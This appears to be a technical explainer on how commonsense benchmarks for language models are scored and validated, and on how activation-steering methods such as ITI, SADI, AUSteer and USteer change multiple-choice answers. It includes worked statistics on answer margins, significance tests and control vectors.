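The gap between models and people on Social IQA depends partly on how the models are tested. Researchers had used this gap to argue that language models lack social common sense. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) reports that scores rose by up to 24% when models saw all three options together instead of judging each alone, and that the gap then largely disappeared for strong models. The earlier comparison had given models a different task from people, who always see the options together.

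### Questions on which people disagree

Better editing can remove duplicates and typos, but it may not settle questions on which people hold different views. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) argue in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* that such differences are common. They draw on ratings from 2,046 people, who each saw 50 short statements from a set of 4,407 and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

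Eighty-nine percent of people agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, but only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Nguyen and colleagues also cite audits in which new annotators disagreed with up to a quarter of a commonsense benchmark's official answers.

One alternative to an answer key is a score based on agreement with other people. The score is √(c · a), where c is the share of statements on which a respondent sides with the majority and a is the share on which the respondent correctly predicts the majority view. Someone who sides with the majority on 90% of statements but correctly predicts its view on only 70% scores about 79%.

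The researchers gave the same questions to 35 language models. The open-weight Mixtral-8x22B scored highest, at 82.3%, but more than two thirds of the models scored below the human median. The small open-weight Mistral 7B scored comparably to much larger closed models such as GPT-4. Models' scores did not correlate significantly with how often users preferred their replies in side-by-side comparisons, or with their results on a conventional commonsense benchmark.

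This does not show that a quarter of the answers in every benchmark are arbitrary. Some of the statements are proverbs and aphorisms, which people are more likely to disagree about, and people who disagree about whether a statement is true may still agree on which of four endings is the most plausible. The majority view also came from human ratings, which gives people some advantage over models. Still, where opinion is divided, a steered model that has kept all its everyday knowledge can lose a point by switching from the official answer to one that many people would choose.

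### Testing scores against other tasks

A benchmark with faulty questions may still rank models correctly if the faults affect all models alike. Gevers and Daelemans tested this with 23 open-weight models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. They ran each model on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA, and on a revision of each (respectively WinoWhat, GoldenSwag, the filtered Social IQA and a paraphrased PIQA).

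The models also took three control tests that depend less on common sense. BLiMP covers grammar, the selected parts of MMLU-Redux cover algebra, logic and college mathematics, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level questions. Eight downstream tasks then served as the criterion, meaning the performance that a good commonsense test ought to predict:

| Downstream task | What the model has to work out | Questions |
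|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What follows from a person's mistaken belief | about 192 |
| CEI | How a speaker feels in a social situation | 31 |
| SARC7 | The type of sarcasm in a remark | about 100 |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | about 121 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | about 201 |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is meant as a request | about 64 |
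| TimeDial | A missing time expression in a dialogue | 60 |
| TRIP | How actions change the state of objects | about 100 |

The main measure is Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' rankings on two tests. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if they are reversed.

Three of the four revised benchmarks ranked the models in largely the same order as the originals. GoldenSwag, for example, drops 85% of HellaSwag's questions but ranks the models similarly. WinoWhat ranked them differently from WinoGrande but was no better at predicting the downstream tasks. Its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. None of the other revisions predicted the tasks reliably better than its original either, so cleaning the questions did not measurably improve criterion validity.

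Commonsense scores had reliable positive correlations mostly with False Beliefs and TRIP. Correlations with SARC7 were also positive for accuracy, but less consistently for macro-F1. Macro-F1 weights each answer label equally, so it penalises a model that keeps repeating one label. For Implicature, several macro-F1 correlations were negative, meaning that models with higher commonsense scores tended to do worse.

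A benchmark score was a poor guide to which model would do best on a given task. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a downstream task by about six places on average. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected average difference among 23 models would be about 7.7 places.

Across all categories, benchmarks also correlated less strongly with tasks from their own area than with tasks from other areas. If Social IQA measured a distinct social ability, it should have predicted social tasks better than physical ones. Physical and event reasoning came closest to the expected pattern. A gain on Social IQA alone is therefore weak evidence that a steering vector has improved social reasoning in particular.

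### Separating common sense from general ability

Larger and newer models tend to do better on almost everything, so two tests can correlate without measuring the same ability. Partial correlation estimates how much of the relationship remains after allowing for such shared causes. For two tests x and y and one other variable z, such as model size, the formula is

r(xy, given z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) · (1 − r(yz)²))

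Suppose two tests correlate at 0.80 with each other, and each correlates at 0.85 with model size. Their partial correlation, controlling for size, is (0.80 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225), or about 0.28, so most of the apparent link between the tests came from size.

Gevers and Daelemans did the equivalent with several variables at once. They converted the scores to ranks, used size, family and control scores to predict each rank, and correlated the prediction errors. No partial correlation remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, though some were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

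With only 23 models, this is weak evidence that the link is absent. Accounting for six families and several other variables leaves the equivalent of roughly a dozen independent observations, so a partial correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant even before the correction. Controlling for family may also remove part of what the tests are meant to detect, since one family could have learnt more about everyday life than another.

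Leave-one-family-out prediction tests whether commonsense scores help to forecast the results of an unfamiliar kind of model. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a regression to five model families, used it to predict the results of every model in the sixth, and repeated this until each family had been left out. Leaving out one model at a time would have made the test too easy, because that model's close relatives would have remained in the data. They ran the procedure twice, once with only size and control scores as predictors and once with commonsense scores added.

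They judged the predictions by R², which is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 when predictions are perfect, 0 when they are only as accurate as predicting the average score for every model, and negative when they are less accurate than that.

Adding the commonsense scores to the regression raised R² for accuracy from about −0.28 to 0.48 on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 on TRIP. Predictions of macro-F1 also improved for both tasks. R² for Presupposition was positive but smaller, at 0.24 for accuracy and 0.08 for macro-F1. Performance on Implicature and Indirect Requests was predictable only when measured by macro-F1, and the researchers could assess TimeDial only by accuracy. For CEI and SARC7, every version of the regression did worse than predicting the average score.

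These gains are consistent with the partial correlations. The regression had no variable for family, so a commonsense score could serve as a sign that an unfamiliar family was generally strong. The control tests may have missed some of that general strength, since they cover only a few areas of grammar, mathematics and graduate-level knowledge. The figures for False Beliefs and TRIP are also the best among several combinations of predictors, and six families are too few for a precise estimate. Gevers and Daelemans treat the results as descriptive and suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP may be easier to predict because, like the benchmarks, they require the model to choose the option that fits a described situation.

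### How to read a score that steering has changed

Flawed tests can still help developers compare models, even if no one has settled what common sense is. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to know which one is better, and faults that affect both versions equally will not change the answer. HellaSwag can be useful for such comparisons. It is large, it works with log-likelihood scoring, which suits small models, and it ranked models in nearly the same order after most of its questions were removed.

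This defence is weaker in a steering experiment. The 23 models differ in size and training, which can raise HellaSwag and TRIP scores together. Steering alters a single model, so its two scores need not move together. If a steering vector makes ungrammatical text less probable, the HellaSwag score could rise without any change in the model's knowledge of events, because about 39% of the questions have an ungrammatical wrong ending. The faults are the same before and after steering, but steering would change how they affect the score.

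A higher HellaSwag score after steering does not by itself show that a model's commonsense reasoning has improved. Scoring the steered and unsteered models both with and without the contexts can help explain the gain. If the gain is just as large without the contexts, the vector has probably changed how the model judges endings in isolation. A gain that depends on the context and also appears on TRIP or False Beliefs would be much better evidence of improved reasoning.

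Drops in score need the same checks as gains. If a refusal vector lowers a model's HellaSwag score by three points, it may have disrupted the model's knowledge of everyday events, or it may have reduced the probability the model assigns to well-formed English. The model may also have switched from the official ending to another that is equally good.

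## How a steering vector changes the answer to a multiple-choice question

A steering vector can change the scores of all four endings of a HellaSwag question and still leave the model's answer as it was. The answer changes only if a different ending comes out on top. The answer margin measures how close a question is to that point. It is the score of the correct option minus the score of the best wrong option:

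m = s(correct) − max s(wrong)

The model is right when the margin m is positive and wrong when it is negative. In the revolving-door question, if "bank" scores −2.0, "department store" −2.3 and every other option lower, m is +0.3.

The margin between two options' logits is easier to work with than their probabilities. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this margin in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* because it should respond more linearly to the activations than a probability, which has also gone through the softmax. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives from the linear representation hypothesis that each extra unit of steering strength changes the log odds of a concept by the same amount.

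### The first-order effect

Let h be the activation at the steered layer before steering. The gradient ∇m lists, for each number in h, how fast the margin changes as that number rises. Steering adds αv to h, so for a small push

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α v·∇m

and the change in the margin is Δm ≈ α v·∇m. If steering modifies several tokens, each token contributes a term of this kind.

The dot product v·∇m multiplies matching entries and adds the results. With the vector v = (2, −1) from the earlier example, a question where ∇m = (0.1, 0.7) has a slope of 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.7 = −0.5, so each unit of α lowers the margin by 0.5. On another question, where ∇m = (0.3, 0.1), the slope is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the same vector raises the margin by 0.5 per unit of α.

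The slope also equals the length of v times the length of ∇m times the cosine of the angle between them. A vector at right angles to the gradient therefore has no first-order effect on the margin, even if it comes from examples that look relevant. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a case close to this. The study steered models on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes whose questions offer two groups of people and an "unknown" option. The vector was the average difference between activations for stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, its cosine with the gradient for the choice between the groups (leaving out the part that affects "unknown") averaged −0.016 over 11 categories, although a vector built this way ought to have affected that choice. A random direction in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about ±0.017.

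The vector did change how often the model answered at all. On 1,500 questions whose text settles the answer, steering switched 20.8% of the answers to "unknown", which is always wrong there. The researchers call this setting a stress test, so the figure is not typical of steering. The seven commonsense tests also have no "unknown" option. The closest comparison is StereoSet, where the third option is an unrelated sentence. Steering barely changed how often the models preferred a meaningful sentence to the unrelated one.

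### When the approximation fails

The formula uses the gradient at the activation before steering. The later layers are not linear, so the gradient changes as steering moves the activation, and the effect of a large steering vector can be far from the estimate.

The estimate can also fail because steering can change which wrong option scores highest. Suppose the bank is 0.3 ahead of the department store and 0.5 ahead of the mall. Each unit of α widens the first gap by 0.2 and narrows the second by 0.4. At α = 2, an estimate based only on the department store gives a margin of +0.7, but the mall is 0.3 ahead of the bank, so the model gets the question wrong. When every gap changes linearly, this error always makes the estimate too high, because the margin is the smallest of the gaps.

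At very large steering strengths, the model's answer no longer depends on the question. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) show why in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. A transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size before computing the logits. As α grows, αv makes up more of that vector, and the logits approach values that depend only on v. The model then gives the same letter for every question, which yields 25% accuracy on a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often.

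Experiments are therefore needed to show how far the effect stays proportional to the vector's length. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered Qwen towards putting verbs in the past tense and Llama towards translating English into Spanish. Their vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on a prompt with correct examples and one with shuffled examples. At full length, the vectors produced 54% and 82% of the margin gain from a reference intervention, which copied in the activations from the correct prompt at all the remaining layers. Shrinking them to the length of the typical difference cut this to 0.7% and 1.7%. A proportional effect would have given about 0.7% and 3.2%, so proportionality fits Qwen well and Llama less well. In both models, a vector strong enough to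 change answers took the activations far outside their usual range.

### One vector and three questions

Suppose a test has three questions with margins of +0.3, −0.2 and +1.5. A steering vector changes these margins linearly, by −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5 per unit of α.

| α | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +1.50 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +1.25 | 3 of 3 |
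| 1 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +1.00 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | −1.70 | +1.80 | −0.50 | 1 of 3 |

A paper that tested only α = 0.5 would report that the vector improves reasoning, one that tested only α = 1 would report that it does no harm, and one that tested only α = 4 would report serious damage. Their conclusions would differ even if all the measurements were correct.

At α = 1, the model gets the same score as without steering, but two of its three answers have changed. It now gets question 2 right and question 1 wrong, so accuracy alone doesn't show the change.

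Accuracy can also move in the opposite direction to the average margin. Between α = 0 and α = 0.5, the average margin falls from 0.53 to 0.45, while accuracy rises from two thirds to 100%. The gain comes from question 2, whose margin was so close to zero that a small increase made the answer correct. On an easy test such as COPA, if a model answers nearly every item with a large margin, a vector can lower all of those margins before any answer changes, so recording margins reveals damage earlier than accuracy does.

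### Inputs that move the wrong way

In experiments, the slopes do differ in sign from question to question. Tan and colleagues were the first to study this for individual questions, using 40 datasets, mostly about a model's persona and behaviour, and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured the margin between the two answers at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. A negative slope means the vector moved the model away from the behaviour it was meant to produce. On several datasets, nearly half of the questions had negative slopes.

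How well steering works seems to depend more on the behaviour being steered than on the model. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. None of these datasets tested commonsense reasoning, though, so the results could be different for HellaSwag or PIQA.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 12 tasks and six models, and reports that average accuracy with steering fell below the unsteered level in at most 1% of cases. It adds that many individual examples could still have moved the wrong way, since larger gains elsewhere would outweigh them in the average.

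Using 36 datasets of two-option questions and Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun found two properties of the training examples that predict which behaviours steer reliably. One is directional agreement, meaning how similar in direction the differences from the individual pairs of examples are. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so it represents each of them well if they all point roughly the same way, but may represent none of them if they scatter. Steering was more reliable on datasets with higher agreement.

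The other sign is separability, meaning how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along the steering direction, compared with the spread within each group. Steering is more reliable when separability is higher. The prompts used to collect the examples mattered less, since seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

An experimenter can check both signs before steering, but they don't guarantee the result. How well a direction separates examples depends on where the activations lie, while its effect on an answer depends on the gradient ∇m. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction separated the examples well but steered the model the opposite way. Adding a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones could likewise lower a model's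 accuracy.

### Letters, positions and lengths

When a prompt lists the options with letters, a steering vector can change the score by biasing the model towards one letter. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, built such a vector deliberately. They had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct write multiple-choice questions, and it put the correct answer first far too often. From activations near the end of the question texts, they computed a difference-of-means vector pointing from answer A to answer B, and added it while the model wrote new questions.

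The steering vector changed the answer to B in 22.2% of 200 questions whose answer had been A. Random vectors of the same length did so in 8% to 10%. Sometimes the model listed the options in a different order and still marked the right one. In other cases only the letter changed. For example, one question asked for the heat involved when a substance melts. The options stayed the same, but the marked answer moved from "heat of fusion" under A to "latent heat" under B, which the researchers count as an error. The model cannot rearrange the options on a benchmark, so steering towards B can affect only which option it chooses.

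Models also prefer options in certain positions. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that Llama models favour the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku favours the last. A vector that happens to counteract such a preference will raise accuracy. Suppose a model's score for A is always 0.4 too high. On some questions, this makes it choose A even though it scores the content of the correct option slightly higher. A vector that lowers the score of A by 0.4 corrects all of those answers without changing how the model reasons about the questions.

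Shuffling the letters when building the vector does not fully remove letter bias. Tan and colleagues balanced A and B across their examples, but the resulting vectors still worked better when the target answer had one letter rather than the other, and the favored letter depended on the dataset. Correcting the model's ordinary preference for a letter would not help, because the bias is in how much steering changes the answer. When Shih and colleagues reassigned the labels in a task, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse, and part of it stayed with the original label.

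Accuracy alone will not reveal a preference for certain answer letters. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that scored 84% on 50 questions, but a count of its answers showed that it had chosen D 22 times and A only 8 times. The system's developers asked each question again with the option texts moved to different letters, and took a majority vote.

Repeating the question with the options reordered also tests the effect of steering. With five options, five arrangements can put each text under each letter once. If steering changes the answer from the department store to the bank in every arrangement, the effect depends on the content of the options, but if it moves the answer to A whether A is the bank or the library, the effect depends on the letter.

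Scoring the full text of each option avoids relying on answer letters but brings back the problem of length. In the earlier example with endings of 3 and 5 tokens, the short ending had the higher sum. If steering raises the log probability of every token by 0.6, the sums become −4.2 for the short ending and −4.0 for the long one, so the long ending wins. The order changes because the long ending has more tokens, not because steering made it more plausible. The averages per token both rise by 0.6, so their order stays the same.

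### Testing a change in accuracy

Steered and unsteered runs use the same questions, so the right comparison is question by question. Let b be the number of answers that steering turns from wrong to right, c the number it turns from right to wrong, and n the number of questions. The change in accuracy is

(b − c) / n

and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to the particular choice of questions, is about

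√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The formula follows from giving each question a value of +1 if steering changed a wrong answer to the right one, −1 if it changed the right answer to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The change in accuracy is the average of these values, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n.

Two vectors tested on 1,000 questions can have the same gain but very different evidence behind it:

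| | Turned right (b) | Turned wrong (c) | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vector | 60 | 40 | 2 points | about 1 point |
| Second vector | 210 | 190 | 2 points | about 2 points |

The first gain is twice its standard error, which is about the usual threshold for statistical significance. The second is no larger than its standard error and could easily be chance. The second vector also changed 400 answers, though it raised accuracy by the same 2 points. Treating the runs with and without steering as separate samples would hide these differences, because at an accuracy of about 70% both gains would have a standard error of about 2 points.

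McNemar's test also tests whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. Li, Song and colleagues applied it to each of their 11 categories and adjusted for the number of tests, since with enough categories some will look significant by chance. The result depended on which answers they allowed. On questions about age, steering had a clear effect when "unknown" was an option and no significant effect when the model had to pick one of the two groups.

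The standard error accounts only for the choice of questions, not the choice of examples used to build the vector. A new set of examples would give a slightly different vector and different values of b and c. Rebuilding the vector several times shows how much this matters. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues rebuilt the vector for one concept five times, the effects on token probabilities varied moderately.

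### Random vectors, separate tuning questions and strength sweeps

Even a significant change may not depend on the vector's direction, because adding any large enough vector disturbs the later layers and changes answers whose margins are near zero. Testing random vectors of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from size alone. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, random vectors produced about 40% of the shift towards B. Without that comparison, the whole 22.2% shift would have seemed to come from the chosen direction.

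A steering vector needs to be compared with several random vectors, because any one of them may help or harm by chance. A steering vector with no special effect would still beat all of 19 random vectors one time in 20, so beating all 19 roughly corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold.

A control has to change the activation by as much as the steering vector does. Li, Song and colleagues report that a random direction had almost no effect, but their method removes some multiple of the part of the activation that lies along the chosen direction, rather than adding a vector. Very little of an activation lies along a random direction, so their control probably changed the activations much less than the real vector did.

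A random vector can also be too weak a control. Shih and colleagues compared their vectors with a random direction and with meaningful ones of the same length, such as the vector for another task. In Llama, the intended vector produced 82% of the reference gain, and none of the others exceeded 9%. In Qwen, three other meaningful vectors reached 61% to 67%, more than the intended vector's 54%, so the intended vector's lead over the random one, which reached 18%, is not good evidence for its direction. For a vector meant to improve common sense, a good additional control would be one built from examples of something unrelated, such as formal and informal writing.

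Experimenters need one set of questions to choose the layer and strength, and another to measure the effect. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 layers at five strengths each, none of the 100 settings has any real effect, and each result has a standard error of 1 point. If the results were independent, the best one would show a gain of about 2.5 points on average. Neighbouring settings give similar answers, so the actual figure is lower, but the best setting will still look better than it is. In the three-question example, α = 0.5 gives a perfect score only because all three margins are positive between 0.4 and 0.6, and that range would be different for other questions.

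Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test the result. Closely related questions must also stay in the same part. BBQ generates many questions from each template, so Li, Song and colleagues kept all the questions from one template together. WinoGrande's twin sentences need to be kept together too, because testing a vector on the sentence about who had more time before school is almost the same as testing it on its own tuning data if it was tuned on the sentence about who had less.

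Even after the settings are fixed, results at other steering strengths are worth reporting, because a strength that suits one model can harm another. In experiments by Li, Song and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on a sample of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 54.5% to 31.8% at α = 8, while Mistral 7B's rose by a point. Qwen's MMLU score was steady up to α = 2, but by then its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had risen by 30%.

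Theory suggests that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model that has learnt its training data perfectly, that a small push in either direction raises the average prediction error in proportion to α², because training has already minimized that error. They found the same U-shaped relationship between error and α in real language models. A benchmark score can still rise, because it depends only on which option the model ranks first on a particular set of questions.

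The sweep should also include negative strengths. If adding a vector makes a model reason better, subtracting it should make the model reason worse. If adding and subtracting it both lower accuracy by a similar amount, steering is more likely to be disrupting the model.

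## Experiments that steer models towards higher commonsense accuracy

In most attempts to raise commonsense accuracy, the experimenter runs the model on each training question with its right answer and again with a wrong one, then compares the activations. The methods differ in which activations they change and by how much. ITI (2023) adds a fixed vector to selected attention heads, SADI (2024) rescales the activations that the current question produces, and AUSteer (February 2026) rescales at most 100 individual activation values. USteer (September 2026) needs no right answers because it pushes the model towards greater confidence in its upcoming output.

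### ITI: choosing attention heads

Li and colleagues developed ITI, or inference-time intervention, to make models more truthful, and later papers use it as a baseline on commonsense tests. It has five steps:

1. Join each question to one of its answers, and record the output x of every attention head at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear classifier on four fifths of the examples to separate true answers from false ones, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
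3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate classifiers.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction θ from the average false answer to the average true one, and the standard deviation σ of the activations along it.
5. While the model writes, replace x with x + ασθ in those heads at every new token.

Many attention heads carry little usable information about truth. In LLaMA 7B, the classifiers for these heads did no better than guessing, while the best head's classifier reached 83.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues found the directions on one half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other. Shifting the best heads raised the main TruthfulQA score, which multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, from 30.5% to 42.3%. Shifting all the heads raised it only to 35.4%, and using random directions raised it to 31.2%. Multiple-choice accuracy, which is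 closer to what a commonsense test measures, rose less, from 25.7% to 28.8%.

### SADI: scaling what the question produces

ITI adds the same vector to every question. Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, argue that a fixed vector can clash with the meaning of a particular question. Their method, SADI, uses the training pairs only to decide where to intervene:

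1. Subtract the activations for the wrong answer from those for the right one at the last token, and average the differences over all pairs.
2. Make a mask M that is 1 for the K elements with the largest average differences and 0 everywhere else. An element can be an attention head, a neuron in a perceptron or a number in a layer's hidden state.
3. For a new question with activations A, use A + δ(A ⊙ M) instead, where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and δ sets the strength.

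Suppose three activations are (0.4, −2.0, 1.1), the mask is (0, 1, 0) and δ is 0.5. SADI changes the activations to (0.4, −3.0, 1.1). If the second activation is 0.2 on another question, SADI raises it to 0.3. The size and direction of the change therefore depend on the question, but nothing in the formula ensures that the change favours the right answer.

The results for Llama 2 7B Chat depend heavily on the test and on the type of element:

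| Llama 2 7B Chat, accuracy in % | COPA | StoryCloze | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 70.8 | 65.1 | 50.9 |
| ITI | 77.2 | 68.5 | 52.8 |
| CAA | 75.2 | 74.7 | 52.6 |
| SADI, attention heads | 78.8 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| SADI, neurons | 82.2 | 67.6 | 51.9 |
| SADI, hidden states | 81.0 | 56.0 | 52.6 |
| Randomly chosen heads, scaled as in SADI | 72.4 | 71.9 | 52.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.2 | 96.5 | 78.4 |

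Scaling attention heads gave the most consistent gains, including almost 15 points on StoryCloze. Scaling hidden states raised accuracy by 10 points on COPA but lowered it by 9 on StoryCloze. The effects also depended on the model. In Mistral 7B, scaling attention heads raised COPA accuracy from 84.8% to 92.0% but lowered BoolQ accuracy from 71.8% to 67.4%, and scaling hidden states lowered BoolQ accuracy to 49.4%.

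Steering random heads instead of the selected ones still produced 1.6 of the 8 points gained on COPA and nearly half of the gain on StoryCloze, so the rest of each gain came from the choice of heads. On WinoGrande, steering random heads came within two questions of steering the selected heads, so that result is almost no evidence that the mask found heads relevant to common sense.

Fine-tuning did far better than any form of steering on all three tests. Adding SADI to the fine-tuned models raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points on COPA and about a quarter of a point on WinoGrande.

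### AUSteer: steering single dimensions

SADI's best version still rescales whole attention heads, each of which outputs 128 numbers in Llama 2 7B. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that these numbers have different effects and that an experimenter should pick them one at a time. When a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the output is a sum over the columns of the matrix:

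Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

Here W₁ to Wₙ are the columns of W. Changing x₁ changes only how much of W₁ the layer adds. Each column promotes certain output tokens, so scaling a single number can make some words more likely and others less likely.

To test this, Feng and colleagues took one attention head in layer 27 of Llama 2 7B Chat and steered every fourth of its dimensions separately on BoolQ. Some dimensions raised accuracy and others lowered it:

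| What they steered | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.52% |
| The whole head, with ITI | 71.56% |
| The whole head, with SADI | 73.70% |
| Dimension 84 alone | 74.53% |

Steering four helpful dimensions together did better still, and adding two harmful ones reduced the gain. The experiment supports the claim that a head mixes useful and harmful dimensions, but it probably overstates the advantage of steering a single dimension. Dimension 84 was the best of 32 candidates, and it beat SADI by only about 27 of 3,270 questions. On a sample question whose answer was "yes", steering this dimension made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If it had the same effect on many questions, it would raise accuracy whenever the model said "no" too often, regardless of how well the model understood the passages.

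Testing every dimension of a model in this way would take too long, so AUSteer ranks them from the training pairs:

1. For each pair, subtract a dimension's activation for the wrong answer from its activation for the right one.
2. Count the share of pairs in which the difference is positive, r⁺, and the share in which it is negative, r⁻. The larger of the two is the dimension's score.
3. Rank the dimensions of all layers by this score and keep the top k, up to 100.
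4. On a new question, replace each chosen activation x with x + γx, where γ = αr⁺ if r⁺ is larger, and γ = −αr⁻ otherwise.

A score based on counts allows comparison between layers, whereas raw differences would favour later layers, where activations are larger. If a dimension is higher for the right answer in 9 of 10 pairs and α is 10, then γ is 9, and an activation of 0.2 becomes 2.0. But an activation of −0.2 becomes −2.0, which is further from the values typical of right answers. Feng and colleagues describe the scaling as preserving the sign of the activation. This is true when γ is positive, but with r⁻ = 0.8 and α = 10, γ is −8 and 0.2 becomes −1.4. Like SADI, the method can therefore move activations in the wrong direction on some questions, and it relies on a search for settings that help overall.

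Feng and colleagues tested one version that steers attention heads and another that steers the perceptrons:

| Model | Test | Unsteered | ITI | SADI | AUSteer, heads | AUSteer, perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | COPA | 70.8 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 75.4 | **82.8** |
| | WinoGrande | 50.9 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 52.8 | **53.3** |
| Gemma 2 9B | COPA | 77.4 | 88.4 | 92.4 | 91.0 | **97.6** |
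| | WinoGrande | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.5 | 70.7 | **70.9** |
| Qwen3 8B | COPA | 89.0 | 90.8 | 93.2 | **95.4** | 90.8 |
| | WinoGrande | 63.6 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 65.4 | **67.3** |

On BoolQ, the better version raised accuracy by 5.8 points with Llama 2 and by less than one point with the other two models. Larger models also improved. Gemma 2 27B rose from 86.0% to 90.2% on COPA and from 63.6% to 67.3% on WinoGrande. A compressed Llama 3.3 70B, which already had 98.6% on COPA, answered three more questions correctly there and gained 1.8 points on WinoGrande.

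The 20-point gain on COPA is too large to be due to chance in the selection of test questions. Gemma 2 9B got 113 of the 500 questions wrong without steering and 12 wrong with it. Steering therefore made at most 12 correct answers wrong and corrected at least 101 wrong ones, so the gain is nearly ten standard errors or more. By contrast, AUSteer leads SADI by only three questions on WinoGrande with Llama 2.

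The choice of dimensions also matters much more for AUSteer than it did for SADI on WinoGrande. Averaged over the three tests above and two arithmetic ones, Gemma 2 9B scored 78.2% unsteered, 79.1% with randomly chosen dimensions and 84.0% with the dimensions AUSteer chose. Adding more dimensions made steering worse. Llama 2's accuracy on COPA fell from 82.8% with fewer than 100 dimensions to 77.2% with 200 and to its unsteered level with 1,000.

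The scores could be inflated because Feng and colleagues searched strengths and numbers of dimensions from 1 to 100 for each task, and do not mention using separate questions for this tuning in the main results. When they searched with only 100 validation questions, the five-task average for Llama 2 was 61.0% instead of 61.3%, compared with 56.0% without steering, so any inflation probably accounts for little of the gain.

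Feng and colleagues also list 1,000 training pairs for COPA, although the 500 questions outside its test set can supply only 500. The pairs may come from an enlarged version of COPA, but if they include test questions, the correct answers to those questions helped to select the dimensions.

### What the low starting scores mean

Steering can also raise accuracy by helping a model handle the prompt. In both papers, the model has to give an answer, and Feng and colleagues count it as correct only if it matches exactly. Under these conditions, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 50.9% on WinoGrande, barely above guessing, whereas *WinoWhat* reports 69.2% for Llama 2 7B. Gemma 2 27B scored 63.6% before steering, compared with a published 83.7%, and did worse than the smaller Gemma 2 9B.

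The steered models are chat versions with extra training, which may explain part of the difference. But a gap of 20 points suggests that they often missed questions they could have answered in another format. Steering recovered less than four of those points for Gemma 2 27B. That gain is useful to someone who has to use that prompt, though a better prompt might achieve more. It is weak evidence of better commonsense reasoning. Scoring the same steered models by log-likelihood would help to separate the two explanations.

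### USteer: pushing towards confidence

USteer avoids training pairs altogether. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, start from the observation that models tend to be more confident when they are right. They measure confidence inside the model with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output layer to an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. This gives a provisional next token. If z is the normalised activation and w is the list of output weights for that token, the confidence score is

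g(z) = (w · z)² / |z|²

The score is high when z points in nearly the same direction as w (or in exactly the opposite one, which is unlikely for the top token). It ignores the length of z. The gradient shows which change to z would raise the score fastest:

∇g(z) = (2(w · z) / |z|²) · (w − ((w · z) / |z|²) z)

The expression in the last bracket is w without the part that lies along z, so a small step turns z towards w. USteer then works back through the normalisation to get the gradient for the layer's actual output x, and makes a single step of length α:

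x ← x + α ∇g / |∇g|

For example, without the normalisation, let w = (1, 0) and z = (3, 4). The score is 3² / 25 = 0.36, and the gradient points along (0.8, −0.6). With α = 0.5, z becomes (3.4, 3.7) and the score rises to about 0.46. The program repeats this update in several late layers for every token the model generates.

The procedure uses no information about which answer is right. It strengthens whichever token a layer currently ranks highest, which can change the output if the model would otherwise have chosen a different token. A changed word early in the reasoning can then lead to a different answer.

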